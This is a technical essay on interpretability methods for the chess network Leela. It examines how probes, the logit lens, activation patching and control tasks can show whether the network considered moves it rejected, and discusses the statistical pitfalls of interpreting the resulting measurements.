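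Lichess publishes stored analyses of this kind. In a sample record, the engine had searched about 162 million nodes (roughly, positions). One line starts with a move to e4, and the player's next move, the third in the line, is to b7. The engine scores this line as an advantage of 1.86 pawns. Another line, scored at 1.76, starts with a move to g3, and the player's next move is to e5. Jenner and colleagues' bilinear probe, which predicts the square of the third move from the square of the first, could train on both lines. If it predicted the same square regardless of the first move, it would get at least one of them wrong.

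Lichess offers more than 6 million puzzles, but each comes with only one line. According to Lichess' *New Puzzles are here!*, the site generated its puzzles by using the engine Stockfish 12 to search 40 million nodes per position, and kept those with a single clear solution, so the alternatives are usually much worse than the solution.

A tree search can provide graded labels. Leela's full engine repeatedly chooses a first move to explore further, and each move's share of these visits can serve as its label. At every step, the search chooses the move a with the highest value of

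Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average result found so far after that move (from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win), P(a) is the policy network's probability for it, N(a) is its number of visits, N is the number of visits to all moves, and c controls how widely the search explores.

Suppose c is 1.75, the best move has a value of 0.9, and two bad moves each have a value of −0.5. The policy network gives one bad move a probability of 40% and the other 0.2%. After 800 visits, the first bad move has had about 14 and the second at most one. A multi-line list would give both moves the same score. Visit counts therefore preserve some information about which bad moves the network suggested, although 14 visits are less than 2% of the total.

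A puzzle from Sandmann and colleagues shows how the labels differ. Black has 23 legal moves and can win by giving up a rook on g4, but Leela moves the rook to f1. The scores below are Stockfish's. The solution's 93% visit share is about the average the researchers found for puzzles of this type, and the other visit shares are invented.

| First move | Chosen by Leela | Puzzle solution | Engine score | Share of visits |
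|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes g4 | no | yes | +6.10 | 93% |
| Rook to f1 | yes | no | −0.05 | 3% |
| Rook to h1 | no | no | −0.15 | 1% |

The chosen-move label puts the winning capture in the same class as 21 other moves, and the puzzle label does the same to the move Leela played. Engine scores separate all three moves, but a researcher still has to decide how close to the best score a move must be to count as an alternative. This position has no alternatives within half a pawn of the best move, two within seven pawns, and 16 within ten.

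### Reading a move from each layer

Leela's final output gives the capture on g4 only 12.1%, down from 88.0% after layer 10. Sandmann and colleagues obtained the layer-10 figure with the logit lens, which applies the network's output head to an intermediate layer.

This takes some care in Leela, because each part of a layer adds its results to the existing activations and then rescales the total. An intermediate layer's activations haven't been through the later rescalings, so the output head doesn't work properly on them. The researchers therefore ran the whole network with the later layers' additions set to zero but their rescaling kept. The output head then turned the activations of all 64 squares into a probability for each legal move.

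The lens has no trained weights of its own, so it hasn't learned to ignore rejected moves, as a probe trained on chosen-move labels might. Other researchers have built trained versions of the lens, but the training rewards agreement with the final output, which would tend to remove the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to study.

They checked that the readings made sense by entering each layer's preferred moves in a tournament. The playing rating rose from 609 after the first layer to around 1,000 in the middle of the network and 2,268 at the end. So the middle layers favour moves that make some sense as chess, but they play far worse than the complete network.

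### Solutions that Leela finds and drops

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move ranks top at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues did, which left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solves.

The forgotten puzzles were filtered to those where Leela finds the rest of the solution from the later positions, so the engine's label for the third move is also the counterfactual label. Without this filter, the engine's line might have been one that Leela would never follow.

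In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen on f1. The probability of this move is 88.3% after layer 12 but falls to 30.6% after layer 13, the second-to-last layer (numbering starts at 0). In the final output it is 5.8%, and Leela retreats the queen to c8 instead. This example is fairly typical, since the solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles and Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move in 68.3%. In 63.4%, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, so the change often comes in the final step before the output head.

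Leela also has an output that predicts the result of the game. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela plays. To get these ratings, the experimenters had to play each move and give Leela the new position, so the result doesn't show that Leela had already identified the correct move. At the original position, the same output gives the player to move only a 21.6% chance of winning on average.

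### What the 79% shows

To test whether Leela represents the rest of the dropped line, Sandmann and colleagues used the same kind of bilinear probe as Jenner and colleagues. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones. Probes on a randomly initialised network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap probably comes from the positions rather than weaker look-ahead.

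The probe receives the target square of the correct first move, because Leela's own first move would point to a different line. It then predicts, for example, where Black's next move will land if the queen takes on f1. Since the probe does not find the rejected first move itself, its accuracy doesn't show that Leela singled that move out. The logit lens provides that evidence.

How to interpret the 79% also depends on which puzzles the probe was trained on. The researchers report a 70/30 split between training and test puzzles and five training runs, but they don't say whether they split the forgotten puzzles, the solved ones or both. They probably trained a separate probe on each set. In that case, the training labels for the forgotten puzzles came from lines Leela didn't play, so training would have favored a probe that used information about those lines. That probe would also have had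 only about 6,000 training puzzles, compared with about 16,500 for the solved set, which could explain some of the lower accuracy.

If they instead trained the probe on solved puzzles and tested it on forgotten ones, the 79% would be more impressive, because it would mean that Leela represents the follow-up to a move in much the same way whether or not it plays that move. Bush and colleagues found something similar for routes in Sokoban.

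On either reading, the experiment lacks a comparison with first moves that were not Leela's top choice at any layer. An engine could supply the best continuation after each of these moves, since it can provide a line for any legal move, including bad ones. The researchers could then give the probe those first moves in the same way. If accuracy stayed near 79%, the activations would contain follow-ups to many legal moves, and the result would be weak evidence of which ones Leela seriously considered. If accuracy fell to the level of a random network, the probe would be detecting something specific to moves Leela had favoured.

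### Cutting one attention entry

The probe also doesn't show whether Leela uses the third move when it scores the first. To find out, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' test, which cuts the attention entry linking the two moves' target squares. They measured the log-odds of the correct move, which Leela doesn't play in these puzzles.

The log-odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6% of them, cutting this entry had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 entries together. In the puzzle with the queen sacrifice on f1, cutting the entry reduced the probability of the sacrifice from 5.8% to 1.0%, a log-odds reduction of 1.79. So Leela was still using information about the follow-up to support a move it had ranked well below its first choice.

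A fall from 5.8% to 1.0% does not change the move Leela plays, so the researchers also measured what happens after layer 13, where the correct move often still ranks first. They used 2,068 puzzles in which it did and in which patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect. Cutting the entry displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other entries. A second attention head contains a similar link. Cutting both links raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% when they instead cut the remaining entry with the most attention in each head.

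These are lower bounds, because information about the third move can reach the first move's square by other paths. Even after both cuts, the correct move kept its lead in more than half of the puzzles. In some of these, the lead may depend on other look-ahead links, but in others it may come mainly from earlier layers favoring checks and captures. A correct move at the top of an intermediate layer therefore does not by itself show that Leela computed the engine's line.

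### Steering Leela back to the solution

To find out why Leela drops these solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured which kinds of moves each layer favours. They used an old version of Stockfish that has hand-written formulas for scoring features of a position, such as the safety of each king and the threats each side is making. For each layer, they calculated how much its favoured moves would change these scores on average. The late layers increasingly favour moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

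They then calculated which change to the activations would most shift the final output toward reducing threats. They averaged this direction over 10,000 positions from games between computers, and pushed the activations at all 64 squares the opposite way after layer 13. They chose the feature, layer and strength using a general set of 10,000 puzzles, on which Leela's solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. With the same settings, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that were also in the general set.

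Random directions helped much less, so this is good evidence that a preference for safety causes much of the forgetting. It is weaker evidence that Leela had already worked out the solution to each of those puzzles. In the general set, the steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where it can't have just restored a move that an earlier layer ranked first. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices and checks, so making Leela more aggressive would find some of them even if Leela hadn't previously computed the right line.

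The steering also had a cost. In the general set, Leela solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before.

### Moves missing from the engine's list

The forgotten puzzles are favourable cases for engine labels, because Sandmann and colleagues selected them so that the engine's best move was one Leela had favoured at some layer. Leela may never have favoured the other moves on an engine's list. Four of the 29 legal moves in another of their puzzles show this problem.

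| Move | Stockfish's rank | Engine score | Highest probability after any layer | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn to g5 (solution) | 1st | +8.54 | 41.9% | 11.2% |
| Queen to d3 (Leela's move) | 2nd | −2.70 | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| Queen to a2 | joint 3rd | −3.09 | 0.5% | 0.48% |
| Queen takes e5 | 14th | −6.70 | 89.6% | 0.49% |

The capture on e5 is a serious mistake, but it ranks first from layer 2 to layer 11. The queen move to a2 stays at or below 0.5% after every layer. If a researcher treated Stockfish's best four moves as Leela's candidates, the list would include the queen move and omit the capture. Training a probe on these labels would penalise it for detecting the capture, as chosen-move labels do.

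A longer list doesn't solve this. Stockfish ranks the capture 14th, but five of the 13 moves above it never reach 5% after any layer. In the puzzle with the rook sacrifice, a bishop retreat to h8 ranks second from layer 5 to layer 10 and reaches 17.6%, but Stockfish ranks it 12th.

This mismatch is probably common, because a player often has to examine a bad move to see that it's bad. An engine's list is most useful for finding good moves that the agent missed or undervalued, and much less useful for finding tempting mistakes that the agent correctly rejected. Ruling out such mistakes is a large part of what deliberation is for.

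### Leela's own probabilities as labels

Leela's final probabilities could serve as labels too, and they come from the agent rather than an outside engine. The output head learned them from the visit counts of earlier searches. If v_m is the share of visits that the search gave to move m, and p_m is Leela's probability for it, then training reduces

−Σ_m v_m log p_m

averaged over many positions. As Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, explain, a network that put everything on one move would pay a large penalty wherever the search had spread its visits. Leela's probabilities therefore tend to stay spread over several promising moves.

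A network's move probabilities are useful for finding its runner-up move. Miłosz and colleagues found that when a larger Leela network failed a puzzle, the solution was its second choice in 71% of cases. A label based on the probabilities would give the solution some weight in those puzzles.

In the puzzle with the rook sacrifice, a probe trained on Leela's probabilities would have targets of 40% for the rook move to f1, 23% for the rook move to h1 and 12% for the winning capture. Training would no longer push the probe's outputs for the capture and the move to h1 towards the same value as its outputs for moves Leela never favoured.

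However, these probabilities are predictions of where a search will spend its visits. A move may get 10% because searches usually spend some visits on moves of that type, even if Leela worked out nothing about it in this position. The search that produces the training data also visits every legal move at least once, so a probability around 0.2% probably means very little. Miłosz and colleagues call visit counts a noisy proxy for the best move when there is no search, which is another reason not to read the probabilities as measured judgements of each move.

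They also can't replace the visit counts. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of the visits. Leela's own output gave it a median of 15.9%. Real visit counts would therefore greatly overstate how strongly the network supports these solutions without search.

The probabilities also come from the end of Leela's computation, when some moves that led in earlier layers have fallen behind. In the puzzle with 29 legal moves, the queen capture that led for ten layers finishes with 0.49%, and the queen move that never led finishes with 0.48%. Labels based on the final output would be almost the same for both moves, even though the logit lens gives them 89.6% and 0.1% after layer 4.

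A researcher could therefore use the logit lens to choose which first moves to study, then use the engine to generate a line after each one. The capture on e5 would never appear among the engine's best few moves, but the researcher could play it on the board and run the engine on the resulting position.

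## What does patching an option the agent did not choose show?

A researcher who has a line for the rejected move can test whether Leela uses it by patching the squares on that line and measuring how the probabilities of the preferred move, A, and the rejected move, B, change. If B is appealing because of a follow-up that lands on h4, then replacing the activations at h4 with those from a board where the follow-up fails should make B less likely and A more likely. This test doesn't need a probe, which could have learned to treat B like a move Leela never considered.

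Cruz ran this test on positions where Leela does not clearly favor either of two first moves. The results are good evidence that Leela looks ahead along both lines, but much weaker evidence that it compares them.

### Finding positions with two lines

Most chess positions branch too quickly for this experiment, so Cruz searched for positions with two plausible first moves, each with one clear continuation.

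| Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Leela gives each first move at least 30% | Keep positions where Leela is torn |
| After each first move, Leela gives at least 70% to one reply and then to one follow-up | Leave one line to look for per branch |
| One branch is the puzzle's solution | Keep positions that Leela is close to solving |
| The player's first and third moves land on four different squares across the two branches | Tell the effects of the squares apart |
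| The solution has three moves and doesn't end in checkmate | Exclude later moves, and checkmates, which Leela seems to handle differently |
| The weaker network finds the first move hard (5% threshold) and the reply obvious (70% threshold) | Exclude easy puzzles and uncertain replies |
| The corrupted board works for both branches | Avoid treating the branches differently |

These rules cut 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles to 609. Cruz reports patching results for 267 puzzles in four groups (36, 111, 49 and 71). The groups differ in which moves share a landing square. In the group of 71, the opponent's reply lands on the same square in both branches.

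Lichess puzzles have only one winning move, so one of the two moves Leela rates highest in each position is normally a mistake. Leela rates the two moves similarly, although they usually differ a lot in strength. The continuation after the mistake is Leela's own prediction, so it is a counterfactual label of the kind described earlier.

Each corrupted board differs from the original by one pawn or piece. Both first moves remain legal, but Leela rates both much lower. Requiring a single change to lower both ratings this much may favour positions where the two lines share a weakness.

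### What happened to the other move

Cruz patched the squares where the player's first and third moves land in each branch. Patching B's landing square consistently made A much more likely, and patching A's landing square did the same for B.

That result would be expected even from a network with no look-ahead. According to Jenner and colleagues, Leela's output head gives a move from square s to square t the score

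z(s→t) = u_s · v_t

where u_s and v_t are lists of 768 numbers that the head computes from the final activations at the two squares. Patching B's landing square late in the network therefore damages B's score directly.

The third-move squares are more informative, because the head doesn't read them when it scores either landing square. Patching the square of A's or B's follow-up often made the other move more likely. So the activations at a square where Leela might move two turns later affect its current choice, even when that square belongs to its second-choice line.

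Two simpler explanations don't fit this result well. The patch didn't copy a preference for A from the corrupted board, because Leela gives both moves a low probability there, and copying all of that board's activations would have made both less likely. General damage would also have made both less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch that damages a network indiscriminately can push its output closer to uniform, and in Cruz's positions both favourites start with a probability of at least 30%.

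### One head, two separate links

Cruz also examined the twelfth attention head in layer 12, which had inspired the bilinear probe. Cruz cut individual attention entries and found that this head carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square within each branch. The test found no significant links between the branches, such as from B's follow-up to A's landing square.

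This is consistent with a network that evaluates the two lines in parallel, but another of Leela's 360 attention heads could carry information between them.

The same head behaved differently in some positions that Cruz built by hand, where two different first moves each lead to checkmate on the player's next turn. It also linked the third move of one branch to the first move of the other. Cruz found no Lichess puzzles of this kind in which Leela's top two moves both worked. In one handmade position, Leela preferred neither checkmate, and the head attended only weakly to the relevant squares. After Cruz changed the position to discourage the rook moves, Leela preferred the checkmates and the head attended to those squares much more strongly.

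A comparison would need links between branches, so these positions deserve a larger study. The links could also have a more ordinary cause, such as a follow-up move from one line that is still useful after the other line's first move. Leela's training may also have included no positions like these.

### Why A rises even without a comparison

Leela gives each move a logit, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Lowering only B's logit therefore makes A more likely.

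Suppose A has a probability of 0.5, B has 0.4 and the remaining moves share 0.1. A patch lowers B's logit by 1 and leaves every other logit alone. B's weight falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × e^(−1), or about 0.147, and the total weight falls from 1 to about 0.747. The new probability of A is

0.5 / 0.747 ≈ 0.67

and its log-odds rise from 0 to about 0.70. In the notation of Cruz's graphs, this is a log-odds reduction of −0.70. (Cruz's written formula has the opposite sign, which is easy to trip over when reading the graphs.) Nothing in this example relates the two moves until the softmax at the very end.

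Now suppose the network does compare them, so that weakening B also raises A's own logit by 0.3.

| Case | A | B | Other moves | Gain in A's log-odds | Ratio of A to other moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before patching | 50% | 40% | 10% | – | 5.0 |
| B's logit falls by 1 | 67% | 20% | 13% | 0.70 | 5.0 |
| B's logit falls by 1 and A's rises by 0.3 | 73% | 16% | 11% | 1.00 | 6.7 |

A becomes more likely in both cases. An experimenter who sees a gain of 0.70 or 1.00 can't tell which case produced it, because they don't know in advance how far B's logit will fall. The ratio of A's probability to those of the other moves distinguishes the two cases, since it changes only when A's logit moves relative to theirs.

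The formula for log-odds shows why:

log-odds of A = z_A − log Σ exp(z_m), summed over every move m except A

A's log-odds therefore combine its own logit with those of all the other options. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem for log-probabilities, which can rise because an answer's own logit rises or because the other answers' logits fall.

Cruz's third-move result is evidence that Leela looks ahead along B. The simplest explanation is that B's logit fell because it depended on the square of B's follow-up move. An experimenter would need to find that A's logit had also changed to show that Leela compares the lines.

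### Reading the raw logits

Raw logits can also mislead, because adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A rise in A's logit therefore means nothing if all the others rise by the same amount. The usual remedy in language models, and the measure Heimersheim and Nanda trust most, is to subtract one answer's logit from another's. Subtracting B's logit from A's won't work here, because a fall in B's logit alone would raise the difference. The better reference is a group of moves unrelated to either line.

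The choice of measure can change which parts of a network look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that in the language model GPT-2 XL, the last token of a sentence's subject looked more important when effects were measured by probability than by logit difference.

For the BT4 position where White can give checkmate on h7, Lin and colleagues report the raw logits before and after they removed the feature that detects the pawn on g2.

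| Move | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7 (checkmate) | 2.04 | 3.53 | 28.8% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 2.26 | −0.79 | 35.8% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 | −2.24 | 26.1% | 0.3% |

The checkmate's log-odds rise by about 3.17, of which 1.49 comes from a rise in its own logit and 1.68 from a fall in the logits of rival moves. For reference, the combined weight of the remaining legal moves, calculated from the probabilities, rises by only about 0.2 on the same scale, so most of the checkmate's 1.49 is a real gain in support.

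Still, the pawn feature may affect each of the three moves separately, raising one score and lowering the other two, so this isn't evidence that the agent compares them.

Lin and colleagues also tested more directly whether the computations behind two moves affect each other. They removed features that influence one of BT4's top two moves and measured the change in later features. In positions where BT4 strongly prefers its first choice, the average effect was 67.1% on features behind the same move and 1.8% on features behind the other. The effect on features behind the same move was also larger in the other groups of positions they tested. This is evidence that BT4, at least, evaluates the moves separately, though an average over many pairs of features could hide a few important links.

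### When the rejected move is unlikely

Near-ties make B easy to study, but Leela has hardly rejected a move that it gives 30% or more. A position from Sandmann and colleagues shows a clearer rejection. A capture on e3 leads with 50.5% after layer 8 but finishes with 0.17%, while a check on h2 finishes with 92.9%. Cruz's rules would exclude this position.

They would have to, if the test depends on watching the winner. Let s be B's share of the probability that A doesn't have. If a patch lowers B's logit by d and changes nothing else, then

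gain in A's log-odds = −log(1 − s(1 − e^(−d)))

In the earlier example, s is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which gives the gain of 0.70. For the capture on e3, s is about 0.024, so removing the capture entirely would raise the log-odds of the check by only 0.024 and its probability from 92.9% to 93.0%.

B's own log-odds avoid this problem because, if only B's logit changes, they fall by the same amount whether B starts at 40% or 0.17%. This is why Sandmann and colleagues could measure an effect on solutions that Leela had already overridden. An experimenter studying clear rejections should therefore measure the rejected move's log-odds.

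At 0.17%, however, the capture's probability may already be too low for patching its follow-up to reduce it further. Several moves in the same position that stay below 1% from layer 7 onwards finish at about the same probability, so the later layers may have already pushed the capture down to the level of an irrelevant move. The experimenter could patch an earlier layer and use the logit lens to read the result after layer 8, where the capture is still the top move.

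The formulas also give some reason to doubt Cruz's explanation for why effects were smaller than in the single-line experiments. Cruz attributes this largely to the probability being split between branches, and adds that half to two thirds of the puzzles weren't true ties. But if patching A's follow-up lowers A's logit by 1, A's log-odds fall by 1 however the probability is split. The patch's effect on B depends on how much probability third moves have, and an uneven split between A and B doesn't by itself make that effect small.

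A more likely reason is that the two-branch puzzles exclude checkmates. Cruz found that the head in layer 12 matters most in positions that lead to checkmate.

### Differences between puzzles

The effect of patching a third-move square depends on where the other moves land. In Cruz's single-line puzzles, it was strongest when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move and the player's next move landed elsewhere. It was weakest when the player's next move landed on the square of the opponent's reply, as in a recapture. In the two-branch experiment, patching the other line had the strongest effect in the groups where the layer-12 head responded strongly.

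Jenner told Filan that the single-line effects were often large where they appeared, but some puzzles had essentially none, even after all the filtering. The team could explain many of these cases after looking at them, though Jenner accepted that these explanations might not convince readers.

An average over 36 or 111 puzzles can be positive even if Leela uses the second line in only some of them. A null result in one position is also only weak evidence that Leela didn't use the second line there, because it may have computed that line in parts of the network that the patch didn't disturb.

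### Backup components

A network may keep the same information in more than one place, so that disturbing one copy leaves the others working. The three BT4 features that carry the bishop's control of h7 are in layers 1, 7 and 8. Lin and colleagues found that these features write to the activations in very similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with an average of 0.17 for random pairs.

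Other components may also become more active when the main one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on a language model in which later components compensated for about 70% of a lost contribution. If the same happened in Leela, a patch that removed 1 unit of support for B would lower B's logit by only 0.3, and in the earlier example A would gain about 0.23 instead of 0.70.

These backups are hard to find in an undisturbed network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measuring components one at a time can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its method first removes the main components, then identifies others whose removal has become more damaging. The method recovered previously documented backups in GPT-2 and also worked on eight other language models.

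But apparent compensation can have other causes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites earlier work that traced part of it to how networks rescale activations between layers. Leela also rescales activations this way. The paper treats each replacement as a dose that can push a network outside its normal range. Activations from a similar chess position are less likely to do this than zeros are, which is one reason to prefer patching here.

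### A cleaner test

A better experiment would keep Cruz's two lines but change the corrupted boards and the measurements:

1. Find positions with a preferred move A and an alternative B. Include near-ties, moves that led in a middle layer and finished low, and moves that Leela never favoured at any layer.
2. Make a corrupted board that spoils B's follow-up but leaves A as good as before. To check this, play A on both boards and compare Leela's evaluations.
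3. Patch the square of B's follow-up and record the raw logits of A, B and a group of unrelated moves. Subtract the average change in the unrelated moves from the changes in A and B.
4. Repeat with other squares, including the follow-up squares of moves Leela never favoured.

The results should be easier to interpret if the corrupted board spoils only line B, because patching traces whatever differs between the two boards. If both lines fail on the corrupted board, the patched square may also carry information about A's failure.

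| B's adjusted logit | A's adjusted logit | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | No change | Leela looks ahead along B and scores A separately |
| Falls | Rises | B's prospects affect A's score, or both moves use the same information |
| Falls | Falls | The square supports both moves, or the patch did general damage |
| No change | Rises | The square matters to A, with no evidence about B's line |
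| No change | No change | Leela doesn't use the square for either move, or another component compensates |

The second row would be the best evidence for a comparison, but it needs a further check. A's logit depends only on the squares where its piece starts and lands, so information about B must reach one of those squares to affect it. The experimenter could use path patching, a version of the technique that lets a change reach only one chosen part of the network, to send the change from B's follow-up only to A's squares and see whether A's logit still rises. If it does, the experimenter would still need to rule out that the network uses the same information to assess A independently of B.

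For the last row, the experimenter could patch in the opposite direction, starting from the board where B's follow-up fails and restoring the original activations at its square. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this works better when either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, because disturbing one has no effect while the other still works, but restoring either one brings the behaviour back.

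Leela's prediction of the game's result offers another test, because Leela computes it from all 64 squares together, without the softmax over moves. In Jenner's unpublished experiment, this prediction collapsed only when the team disturbed both winning moves.

That pattern can appear just because the effects are measured in win probability. Suppose each line adds 3 to the log-odds of winning, starting from 0. Leela's chance of winning is 99.8% with both lines intact, 95.3% without one, and 50% without either. Removing both lowers it by about 50 percentage points, far more than twice the 4.5-point drop from removing one, even though the two contributions add up in log-odds. The pattern would show that Leela treats either line as sufficient only if the combined effect also exceeded the sum of the separate effects in log-odds.

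## Does decoding a rejected option show that the agent considered it?

Decoding a rejected option doesn't by itself show that the agent considered it. A chess position determines the best continuation after every legal move, including moves that Leela never considered. Probes can learn to predict those continuations from counterfactual labels and engine-derived lines, but Leela's activations also encode the position, so a probe may be computing the answer from that. This is the main objection to all the label remedies, and it applies even if the probe is perfectly accurate.

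### Three explanations for an accurate probe

Sion gives three explanations for a probe that can read a path the model didn't take, and notes that more than one can be true. One example is the puzzle where a knight goes to g6, a pawn captures it and a rook gives checkmate on h4. Suppose Leela rejects the knight move, and a probe trained on counterfactual labels correctly predicts that the rook would have gone to h4.

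The activations may simply encode relations in the environment. Jenner and colleagues found 29 attention heads in Leela that closely follow the squares a rook can reach. Leela may record that the rook can reach h4 without ever connecting this fact with the knight move.

Alternatively, the network may have worked out the knight move's consequences, following the line to checkmate before choosing another move. The knight move was a candidate only if this explanation is correct.

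The probe may instead have learned to reconstruct the answer itself, by combining the positions of the king, rook and pawns into a prediction that Leela never made.

A probe can also succeed by reading a copy of the input. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a language model's instructions stated a secret bit, and a probe recovered it perfectly. The paper cautions that the probe may have read only a retained copy of the instructions rather than something the model computed. Leela's input is the whole board, so the same caution applies to every chess probe.

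### Sion's attempts to separate them

Sion tested Gemma-4-31B, a language model from Google, on small worlds described in text. Each world has two possible first moves, A and B, rules for which state leads to which, and rewards at the ends of the paths. The model answers with one letter, and the probe reads its activations just before it answers. In a preliminary check, the model chose correctly in 48 of 60 worlds with four-step paths.

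Sion originally planned to decode the last state on the unchosen path. But in all 300 pilot worlds, that state had the smallest reward printed in the text, so a decoder could find it by comparing numbers. Sion switched to a state in the middle of the path, and on that target the text-and-choice baseline beat the probe.

The probe's failure was weak evidence about unchosen paths, because the probe couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt named. It matched the model's activations against a fixed representation of each state's name. When Sion instead used the activations from where the model reads each name, accuracy on the middle state rose to as much as 82%. But a decoder that found the chosen state and picked the other one got both worlds in a pair right 81.8% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the probe.

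The matched worlds removed that shortcut. Before interpreting the result, Sion checked that the probe could read comparable facts about the chosen path. The probe identified the first state from 12 possibilities 88.6% of the time. It identified the chosen continuation 75.6% of the time and the unchosen one 52.1% of the time.

In those worlds, the model read the candidates' names before the rules that differed between the two worlds, so the activations at the names were identical in both. When the differing rules came first, accuracy rose to 70.3%. Three decoders that had the names' activations but not the model's actual state before answering scored between 44.5% and 51.7%.

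This is the most suggestive result in the paper, although Sion ran the comparison only after the planned analyses. It doesn't show that the model worked out the unchosen path to make its choice. The model could have marked which states lead to a reward as it read the rules, and a decoder could also trace the rules backwards from the rewards.

Sion's framework lists four kinds of evidence, each of which needs its own test.

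| Evidence | Test | Sion's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The signal is specific to the alternative | Change the unchosen path and keep the choice the same | Tested |
| Simple reconstruction doesn't explain it | Compare with decoders that have only the text, the choice or the names | Tested |
| The network computes the path | Change how much search the task needs and look for matching changes inside the network | Not tested |
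| The path affects the choice | Alter its representation and measure the effect | Not tested |

### Raw inputs and random networks

Bush and colleagues used a raw-board baseline in Sokoban, and Jenner and colleagues used a randomly initialized copy of Leela, to test whether a probe is solving the task by itself. A probe that beats both baselines is unlikely to be doing that, but it could still be relying on environmental relations. A trained network may turn the board into features such as attacked squares and pinned pieces, and a simple probe could work out a continuation from these more easily than from raw piece positions, even for a move the network never considered.

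A strong baseline can also hide what a network has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the language model ELMo. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained version, so training appeared to have added almost nothing. But the two probes probably succeeded in different ways, since the untrained network made it easier to recognise individual words and memorise their usual labels.

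### Control tasks with arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang measured this kind of memorisation with a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always have label 12, for example. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They then defined

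selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and compared several kinds of probe. The parent task asks which other word in the sentence a word depends on grammatically.

| Probe | Task | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Part of speech | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | Part of speech | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Bilinear | Parent | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
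| One hidden layer | Parent | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The two part-of-speech probes are almost equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer is much better at memorising arbitrary labels. The bilinear result matters for chess because the probes that predict Leela's third move are also bilinear. Their smaller matrices probably limit memorisation, but a control task would measure how much. Selectivity was also higher for the trained version of ELMo (31.4) than for the untrained version (20.6).

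Chess positions rarely repeat, so a chess control has to assign its labels to something that does, such as a combination of piece and landing square. An experimenter could give each combination a random follow-up, so that "knight to g6" always has the label c2. A stricter control would shuffle the real follow-ups among positions with the same rejected move. This would preserve how often a rook move to h4 follows a knight move to g6, but remove the link between each follow-up and its particular board.

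Recent work on language models uses similar controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels among states at the same position in the model's reasoning, so that knowing the position alone couldn't help a probe. All 50 main probes beat this control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs. This control would suit probes that predict several moves of a line.

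Selectivity depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task's random labels reward pure memorisation, which makes it a poor match for a natural task.

For rejected moves, a more serious limitation of control tasks is that they can expose memorisation but can't rule out reconstruction. A probe that calculates chess continuations from the board would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, which can't be calculated from the board, so its selectivity would be high.

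Changing the size of a probe gives some evidence about whether it reconstructs the agent's move by solving the task itself. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes predicted the next move of an agent in a navigation task. After the agent had reasoned in writing, a one-layer probe scored 50.6% and a two-layer probe 66.5%, while a four-layer probe did worse than the two-layer one. If the probes were solving the task themselves, we might expect the largest to do best. But the four-layer probe may have done worse because large probes are harder to train, and the 16-point gain from a second layer could mean that this layer solves part of the task.

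### Scoring without the chosen move

A probe can look as if it detects candidates when it has only found the chosen move. In the earlier example, the agent considers three of 30 legal moves and plays one. Compare each of the three candidates with each of the 27 other moves, and count how often the candidate gets the higher score, with half a point for a tie. A probe that marks only the chosen move wins 27 of the 81 comparisons and ties the other 54, for a score of

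(27 + 54/2) / 81 = 67%

Removing the chosen move leaves 54 comparisons, all of them ties. The score therefore falls to 50%, which correctly shows that the probe provides no information about the rejected candidates.

This control doesn't explain why a probe scores above 50%. If both rejected candidates are captures and the other 27 moves are quiet, a probe that detects captures will score 100%.

### Matched negatives

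A matched negative is a move that looks as plausible as a rejected candidate but that the agent didn't consider. In the capture example, the experimenter would compare the rejected captures with other captures of similar strength. A probe that only detects captures would then drop to 50%.

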